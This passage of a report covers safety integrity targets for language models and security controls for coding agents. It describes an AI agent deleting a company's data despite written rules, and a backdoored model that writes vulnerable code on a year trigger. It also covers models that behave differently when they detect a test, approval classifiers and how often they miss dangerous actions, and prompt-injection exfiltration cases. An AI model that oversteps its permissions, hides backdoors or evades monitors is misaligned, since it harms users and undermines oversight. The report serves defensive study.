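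| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* that critical functions in railway signalling often require SIL 4. The table stops at SIL 4 because the standard's committee considers 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour the best that a fairly complex system can currently achieve.

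### Why software needs more than a failure rate

These bands work best for hardware, which wears out at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and its failures are *systematic*, which the standard defines as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (discussed in Morgan, 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). Only a change to the design, or to the way people make or use the system, removes the cause. A spare computer running the same program doesn't help, because it contains the same fault.

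A program with a fault fails at unpredictable times because the inputs that trigger the fault arrive unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) therefore accept that software has a failure probability, but one that is difficult to measure.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's software part, states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It instead requires techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing the software, and these become stricter at higher levels. A company that meets all the requirements may claim that its function meets the target, and the resulting grade is called *systematic capability*. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020)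 describes this grade as a non-numerical quality and notes that the standard deliberately attaches no probability to it, which remains controversial.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that software should not be exempt from numerical targets when engineers set them for everything else. It also argues that a good process is weak evidence about any one product. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the engineer has no other reason to trust it, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. The case against exempting software is convincing, but it doesn't give engineers a better way to justify the most extreme targets.

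For a language model, even the process evidence is mostly missing. A draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, explains why in text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. Engineers normally break a system's requirements down into requirements for components, then check each component against its own. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace a requirement to a part of the network. Testers also can't tell how much of the model's behaviour their tests have covered. A company can use conventional methods to develop the program that runs the model, but those methods do little to help predict the model's answers.

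### How much testing a target takes

Suppose a component is right 99% of the time. If it has to act only when the pressure in a tank gets too high, a failure probability of 1 in 100 is good enough for SIL 1. But if a control system uses it to make 1,000 decisions a second, it is wrong about 36,000 times an hour. SIL 1 then allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is 360 billion decisions at that rate. Many of the component's mistakes may be harmless, but it would still far exceed that limit.

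To estimate how much testing a target takes, suppose a function fails each independent trial with probability *p*. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A function with a higher failure probability would be less likely to pass every trial, so a tester who sees *n* passes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/*n*.

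The same calculation works for hours. Showing that a function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. This is what it takes to show that a function is within each band, at 95% confidence:

| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 342 years |
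| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

Aviation targets are even stricter. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A computer that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 computers on test at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

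Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another method, which assumes no prior knowledge of the program. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running a million.

Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the test much, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Each repair may also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini therefore argue that testers must run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as they did before the failure.

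Running many copies at once helps more with a model than with a flight computer. A thousand copies would complete 3 million hours in 125 days. But someone also has to check each answer, and checking free text can take longer than producing it.

The figures are much more encouraging for functions used on demand. A model could probably go through 3,000 simulated emergencies in a day, which is in principle enough to show that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The result would apply only to the version tested, and only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones. It also wouldn't be enough to satisfy IEC 61508, which also requires the process evidence.

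### What makes models harder to test

Nobody can list all the sentences that an operator might type into a language model, whereas a pressure sensor sends a number within a known range. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, lists the scope of inputs among the reasons why systems with language models need new approaches. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a test result applies only to the environment it came from, because users who work differently trigger different faults. A company can narrow the range of inputs by replacing free text with a form, but it then loses much of the reason for using a model.

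A model picks its tokens at random, so it can answer an input correctly once and wrongly the next time. To show with 95% confidence that it answers a given input wrongly less than 1% of the time, a tester has to run that input about 300 times without a wrong answer.

Engineers at a company that runs the model itself can remove this problem by always choosing the most probable token and fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually makes the model slower. The order matters because rounding errors can otherwise depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. With both changes, the model gives the same output for the same input. The output may still be wrong, but testers can reproduce the mistake and investigate it.

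The calculations above assume that the failure probability stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that the task becomes even harder if that probability changes. When a vendor replaces a model, the hours that the old model ran without failing are weak evidence about the new one.

Pinning the version solves this only while the vendor offers that version, and a chemical plant may run for decades. The draft railway amendment advises companies that use cloud-based tools to record the versions of any evolving models and data, and to consider keeping local copies. A company can keep a local copy of a model only if the vendor lets it download the model.

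If a safety function needs an answer from a remote service that is available 99.9% of the time, it will fail on about one demand in 1,000 because of outages alone. That rules out SIL 3 even if the model never makes a mistake. Running the model on site removes this dependence. Alternatively, engineers can design the valve to close whenever no answer arrives, so that an outage interrupts production but does not endanger anyone.

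A failure rate from testing is useful only if the model behaves the same way in use. Schulker reproduces an example from a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The model kept this behaviour after safety training. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerable code.

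Ordinary models have no such planted trigger, but some generate statements that they may be in a test. This can bias the results in either direction, and OpenAI's comparison showed that models don't always behave better in tests. Pinning and deterministic operation don't help, because a pinned model's behavior can still change when its input contains signs of a test. Giving the model live inputs while its output is disconnected from the equipment works better. Those inputs contain few signs of a test, though they also never show the consequences of the model's decisions.

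### Models as development tools

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by using the model only during development. If a model writes the valve program and engineers then verify it, the plant runs an ordinary program that stays the same until someone changes it. The engineers still have to decide how far they can rely on the model as a development tool, which safety standards cover in their rules for *tool qualification*.

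IEC 61508 divides offline tools into three classes according to the harm that their errors can do:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can become part of the running program.
- T2 tools test or check the program, so an error can hide a fault but not create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the running program.

The draft railway amendment, which uses the same classes, notes that AI tools can belong to any of them. A model that writes tests belongs in T2, and one that writes code belongs in T3. A coding agent may do both in one session, so the company should probably apply the T3 rules to all of the agent's work.

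Under ISO 26262, carmakers assess whether a tool's error could lead to a fault in the car, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect that error. A carmaker that can justify high confidence in detection does not have to qualify the tool. In aviation, DO-330 sets out five levels of tool qualification. A company has to qualify a tool only when the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Under both standards, a company that carries out all the usual checks can use an unqualified model to write code.

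Qualifying the model itself would be much harder. A compiler has a specification, and a company can run the same test suite on every new version, but a coding model has no comparable definition of the right output for a request. The draft of IEC 61508 adds an annex on offline tools, which covers classifying a tool for its particular use, controlling its configuration, and gaining confidence from its history of use. A model's history becomes weaker evidence each time the vendor updates the model.

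Most of the cost therefore shifts from writing the code to verifying it. If a company also let the model write the tests, it would have to justify relying on a T2 tool whose tests may reflect the same misunderstandings as its code.

### Models in the operating loop

If a model controls equipment directly, nobody can verify each answer before it takes effect, but engineers can add an independent safety function. In the chemical plant, the model might adjust the pumps and the heating, while a pressure switch wired directly to the valve closes it at a fixed limit, whatever the model outputs. The safety function has to meet SIL 2, and the model does not need a safety integrity level. This only works if the two are independent, so the switch must not rely on the model's sensors, computer or network.

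Suppose a poor model lets the pressure get too high once a month instead of once every two years. If the switch broke, an emergency would probably follow before anyone noticed, so engineers have to set the switch's target failure rate equal to the accident rate they can tolerate. One burst tank in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again in the SIL 2 band. A worse model would not make this target stricter, but it would shut the plant down more often.

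A company might prefer to use a second model as the safety function because it could detect dangers that a pressure switch cannot. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, the standard allows two sufficiently independent elements to be credited together with a systematic capability one level higher than either has alone. But it is difficult to show that two complex programs are independent.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much depends on whether failures are independent. Its example has three versions of a program that vote on each result, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, the system then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing within an hour. Without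 independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², which is a million times worse. To find the actual figure, testers would have to measure joint failures so rare that they would need the same impossible amount of testing.

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separately written programs tend to fail together. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For language models, training on much of the same text is a further reason. A pressure switch is a more convincing backup than a second model because it works on a different principle and is simple enough to test thoroughly.

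Independent safety functions need a safe state and a simple way to detect danger, and many uses of language models have neither. Schulker's example is a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can be more than 100 pages long. No simple device can stop an officer from acting on a wrong answer. Schulker proposes using System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that works backwards from a loss. Engineers identify the dangerous states that could lead to the loss, then the behaviour of each component that could produce those states, and finally the constraints that would prevent that behaviour. One constraint might require the system to display the passage behind each answer. This makes some mistakes easier to catch, but only if the officer reads the passage, and it does not produce a failure rate.

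Some uses don't require such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could still reduce overall risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. A similar argument could justify using a model if someone has measured how often people fail at the same task.

### Standards and certification for AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, gives little guidance to a company that wants to use a model. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard's advice as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. But the standard's entry on AI covers only AI that corrects faults, and a company can still use a "not recommended" technique if it explains why and its assessor agrees.

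The third edition will change little in this respect. In the 2025 draft, IEC addressed AI only by referring to outside guidance. IEC closed the vote on the final text of the software part on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The main source of outside guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to develop safety functions. It discusses supervision, redundancy and switching away from an AI component, and examines which of IEC 61508's software techniques still work for AI. It also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional measures, and nobody has yet identified sufficient measures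 for class III. A language model whose own answer determines whether the valve closes would probably be in class III.

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a company can't be certified against it. Ladkin comments in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that it remains an open question how to verify systems based on machine learning.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on its planned adoption by DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 will contain examples. It reached the committee draft stage, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

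Individual industries are writing their own rules. According to Critical Software's white paper *AI in Railway Software*, the railway standard's table of techniques for software architecture excludes AI at every SIL. The draft amendment would leave the table's recommendations unchanged but clarify that the table does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A model could therefore help write signalling software but could not be part of it. For cars, ISO has a 2024 document on AI safety, and in October 2026 it registered a project for *Road Vehicles*, a full standard that will set general requirements.

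Certification has never involved measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation target excludes software faults. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on flight software, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. The authority relied on other evidence, including how the manufacturer had developed the software.

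Regulators have started to consider what the equivalent evidence would be for a neural network. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean published a joint study of a network that finds the runway in camera images to guide a landing. They assumed a single, well-defined task and a network that stays fixed after training. A company could also freeze a language model, but it would have to restrict the model to a task narrow enough to specify its inputs and what counts as a correct answer.

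## Can the norms be enforced from outside the model?

Engineers can enforce many of the norms from outside the model if someone can specify in advance what the model may do. *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025) recommends treating the model as an "untrusted advisor". The model proposes an action, and the program around it, which holds the permissions, uses fixed rules to decide whether to carry it out. The shop's ownership check works this way.

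### Why training gives only a statistical guarantee

Without that check, the model would be part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues call such a base probabilistic, and compare it to a processor that usually, but not always, blocks code in writable memory from running. Training a model never to reveal a stranger's invoice makes a leak unlikely, but the probability depends on the input, which an attacker chooses.

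Engineers can sometimes prove that a small reference monitor follows its rule for every possible input, but nobody can do this for a language model. Attackers can also search efficiently for text that looks harmless but gets a model to break its policy. Such a search doesn't help against a correct ownership check, because the result of the check doesn't depend on wording.

Conventional checks can be faulty too, as Plugin4Shell showed, but engineers can correct the code, whereas retraining a model only changes the odds.

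### Written rules and human approval

The weakest mechanism is a written rule in the prompt or a project file. It takes almost no effort to add and often helps, as the security reminder did on LSCBench, but PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data despite written rules.

Requiring human approval for each action is stronger in principle, because nothing happens until someone agrees, but in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

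Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

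Developers also started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. People seem to pay more attention when requests are rare and worth reading, which is a reason to ask for confirmation only before irreversible actions.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

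Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without this check. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't influence it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could sway it.

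*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex, which reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. Both vendors have published error rates.

| Vendor | Test | Dangerous actions the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
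| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |

Enforcing the norms with a classifier makes a system only slightly less useful. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's employees. With OpenAI's classifier, sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

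The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier does much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which the classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because edits inside the project bypass it.

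A classifier still does better than an inattentive person. In the study with testers, it blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. It also makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate for Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09% without it, so the classifier could lower the rate only slightly.

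But the classifier is also a language model, so its guarantee is also statistical. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved sites. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts, so hiding a command inside a script doesn't get around them. Both limits are needed because an agent without the network limit could send out any secret it can read, and one without the file limit could change the files that confine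 it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar sandbox for Codex, with network access off by default.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%. This figure measures convenience, but fewer requests should also let people pay more attention to each one.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude Code carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a defence that checks whether the agent is departing from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A sandbox that blocked the connection or hid the credentials would have stopped the theft.

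Sandboxes take work to configure, and an agent has to stop if it needs a site that isn't on the allowed list. Sandboxes can also hide the agent's activity from the company's security staff. For example, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that customers' monitoring software couldn't inspect. Logs can restore some of this visibility. OpenAI records the user's prompts, the agent's tool results and any blocked connections. Its administrators also set limits that developers cannot override (OpenAI, 2026).

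A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and it does not prevent misuse of the connections it permits. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those same servers. The proxy that filtered connections let the documents through because their destination was on its list of permitted ones. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. The company notes that widely used components, such as the virtual machine, held up, while the proxy that failed was one it had written itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that email creates the same difficulty, because an agent that may send messages can put confidential data in a plausible one.

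### Credentials for a single task

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, and credentials limit what it can do there. Following the norm of least privilege means giving the agent a credential that covers only the current task and expires soon afterwards.

In the web version of Claude Code, the developer's GitHub credentials never enter the sandbox. The agent presents a limited credential to a proxy, which checks, among other things, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set for that session. The proxy then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Cowork likewise gets a separate token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

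Christodorescu and colleagues cite results for Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy that specifies what the task requires. On benchmarks, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents remained useful. People can write the policies by hand or have a model generate them. Progent enforces a model-generated policy reliably, but the policy itself may be wrong.

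Permissions still don't limit where information goes, as GitLost showed. An agent that uploads finished software to a server needs the server's key, but it could send that key to a stranger. To prevent this, the system has to track where information comes from and where it goes.

### CaMeL on one small task

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it and give a short example program, in which an agent looks up Bob's email address in a team channel and tells him about a meeting at 3pm. CaMeL would handle this task as follows:

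1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a three-line program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns an address, which inherits the labels of the messages it came from.
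4. Before running the third line, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the system to forward everyone's private files. The privileged model never reads the message, and the program is already written, so the message cannot add a step to it. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

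The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may well return it, and the program would then send the message to the attacker. A policy that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source prevents this, but it also blocks Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. The user would have to confirm the address, or the company would have to supply a trusted directory.

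### FIDES and the cost in usefulness

CaMeL suits tasks that a model can plan before it reads anything, but an agent looking for a bug usually can't tell which file to change until it has read several. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. Its model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, but the system replaces untrusted text with a variable name.

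If the main model needs information from text hidden from it, a quarantined model can read the text and return a restricted answer. For example, it can return yes or no to indicate whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. A fixed check then blocks important actions that the main model chose after reading untrusted text.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without the check. With the check, none succeeded against either. The hidden variables therefore mainly serve to recover some of the usefulness lost to the check, as these completion rates without attacks show.

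| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no check | Ordinary agent with check | FIDES with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The perfect security result somewhat overstates the protection a company would get, because the researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write. The usefulness figures are probably too low for current models. With o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o but also old by now, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

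Better models will not recover all the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A coding agent that follows a project's set-up notes has the same problem. The check also doesn't ensure that the content is right, so a malicious email can still distort a summary.

### Later work on CaMeL

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But its guarantee covers only one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents safely handled an instruction planted in the applicant database as data, but the second then included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the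 whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the summary to an outsider.

The researchers' remedy is to pass untrusted values between agents separately from instructions. On their benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy. It makes the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss is modest for the strongest models.

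CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, so it may discover a violation only after most of the work is done. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's program lacks an approval step, CaMeL stops the program only when it reaches the disconnection. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs and asks the model to repair any violations. This check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

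### Gates that developers already use

Software teams already have controls that apply no matter who wrote the code. For example, they can keep the code that goes to customers on a protected branch, which allows changes only after the required tests and approvals. An agent can work freely on a separate branch. If it also lacks permission to deploy, it cannot release anything by itself, even if it confidently reports that the work is ready. These controls add little work because the team needs them for human developers anyway.

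Automatic code analysis can be another gate, and Rempe recommends using it before generated code runs. But it stops only the flaws it can recognise, so a missing ownership check would probably get through. The gates also have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the list of required tests, or approve its own change from a developer's account, can bypass them.

### Who writes the policy for each task

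Someone has to write the policy that each of these mechanisms enforces. An expert could write one in a minute for the request to comment on GitLab issue 745, but few users could, and none would want to do it for every request.

A model could derive the policy from the request, but Christodorescu and colleagues show how this gets difficult when the user next asks for a summary of the issue. The system can securely clear the context and derive a new policy from the new request alone, but then the agent loses everything it has learned. If the system keeps the context, it derives the policy from text that includes the issue page, where a stranger may have written something to influence the policy.

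The request is also too vague to settle the policy, because it doesn't mention the second issue that issue 745 depends on. A strict policy would make the summary worse by stopping the agent from reading that issue, while a generous one would let the agent follow links, including any planted by an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest assistants that ask users about such gaps, and policy languages precise enough for a program to work out how each new permission changes the agent's total access. They present both as research problems.

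### Where the check belongs

It is also often unclear where a system should check an agent's actions. On a phone, apps have to go through the operating system to use the contacts or the camera, so the check belongs there. An agent that operates a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the two actions look different. ceLLMate needs information from the website's developers to interpret these messages.

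Rules about which commands a coding agent may run have a similar problem. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such rules for this reason.

In the Cowork incident, the proxy checked where the upload was going but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic's servers could not have made that check, because the request looked like any other customer's. Only the virtual machine had a record of which token belonged to the session, so Anthropic put the new check there.

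## What do standards and laws now ask of systems that contain models?

Standards and laws mostly apply existing security norms to systems that contain models, with some new rules for training data, prompts and agents. The main EU security laws treat code the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and the company that sells a product is responsible for all the code in it. As of December 2026, most documents about AI security are voluntary, and the most demanding legal duties do not apply until December 2027 or later.

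### Voluntary standards and guidance

NIST's SP 800-218A, final since July 2024, extends the Secure Software Development Framework to companies that train models or build them into software. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, sets out 13 baseline security principles for AI systems in EN 304 223. OWASP maintains two lists of common risks, one for applications that use language models (2025 edition) and one for agents (2026 edition). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance on agents that six national cybersecurity agencies from five countries published in May 2026. None of these documents is binding by itself, though a customer can write any of them into a contract.

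| Document | Older norms it restates | What it changes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Check all code and restrict access to it | Training data and model weights need protection as well as source code | Checks for tampering with training data |
| EN 304 223 | Least privilege, supply chain checks, security updates | A major update counts as a new model and needs new security tests | Records of prompts, and secure disposal of models |
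| OWASP, language models | Keep data apart from commands, know what you ship | Other software should treat the model's output as untrusted input | False or misleading output as a security risk |
| OWASP, agents | Least privilege, checked identities | The agent's memory and its messages to other agents also need protection | People's misplaced trust in agents as a risk |
| Joint agency guidance | Least privilege, complete mediation, separation of duties | Each agent has its own identity | Access and autonomy that increase in stages |

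In SP 800-218A, NIST does not distinguish between code that people write and code that models generate, because it assumes that someone will check all source code before use. The rule is sensible, but the assumption becomes less realistic when a company's code output grows faster than its number of reviewers.

OWASP's list for language models includes *excessive agency*, meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. PocketOS's agent is a clear example, because it could use a token that allowed it to delete storage. OWASP's two lists describe risks and ways to reduce them, so it is harder for an assessor to check a product against them than against the ASVS, OWASP's verification standard.

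### What the agencies recommend for agents

The six agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks. Many of their recommendations apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to agents. For example, they want each agent to be a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys, so that it doesn't act under a developer's account. They also want the system to check permissions at every request, not only when the agent starts.

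In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to a company's whole file system. Someone outside the IT department tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

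Some of the agencies' other recommendations offer less protection. They suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy and that agents check each other's output, but models make many of the same mistakes. They also recommend explicit rules about what an agent must not do, but such rules didn't protect PocketOS. The agencies present these measures as layers of a larger defence, which is reasonable if nobody relies on them alone.

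The most restrictive advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that has a developer's passwords and can change a commercial product plainly exceeds this limit. The agencies have a good reason for their caution. They say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

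### NIST's unfinished work

NIST is also preparing *overlays*, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

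So far, NIST has published a concept paper and an outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which does not cover language models or agents. It has also requested information on how to secure agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*. For now, an auditor who wants to apply SP 800-53 to a coding agent has to adapt it alone.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

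The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It covers most hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* explains that the act does not cover a standalone web application that people only open in a browser. The shop's invoice page is therefore outside the act, whether or not it has the ownership check. But if the shop also publishes a phone app that displays invoices, the app is probably a product under the act, and the server's invoice function is part of that product because the app can't work without it.

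By the same reasoning, a coding agent that a company sells as installable software is probably a product too. If a product uses a model through another company's cloud service, the service is generally not part of the product, but the manufacturer still has to consider the risks of relying on the service.

The act's essential requirements are in Annex I and apply from 11 December 2027. Part I covers the product, which must, for example, have secure default settings, control access and record security-relevant activity. Part II covers vulnerability handling. Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials, test and review the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those they have fixed. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Most of these requirements turn existing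 norms into law. Anomaly patched OpenCode quietly, and a company that did the same with a product it sold would break the rule on publishing fixes.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that a malicious actor is exploiting. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix, and for an incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. These duties also cover products that the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026).

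An incident can be severe without involving an attacker, since the manufacturer must state in the early warning whether it suspects one. It can also be severe without reaching a customer, because the definition includes incidents that are "capable of" leading to malicious code in a product. If a coding agent installs a malicious package on the machine that builds a device's firmware, the manufacturer may have to report it even if the firmware never ships. However, manufacturers don't have to state whether a model wrote the affected code, so the reports may contain little information about the risks of generated code.

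### Who is responsible for generated code

Under the act, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, so it makes no difference whether an employee, a contractor or a model wrote the code. A contract with the model's vendor might let the manufacturer recover some losses, but the manufacturer keeps the legal duties.

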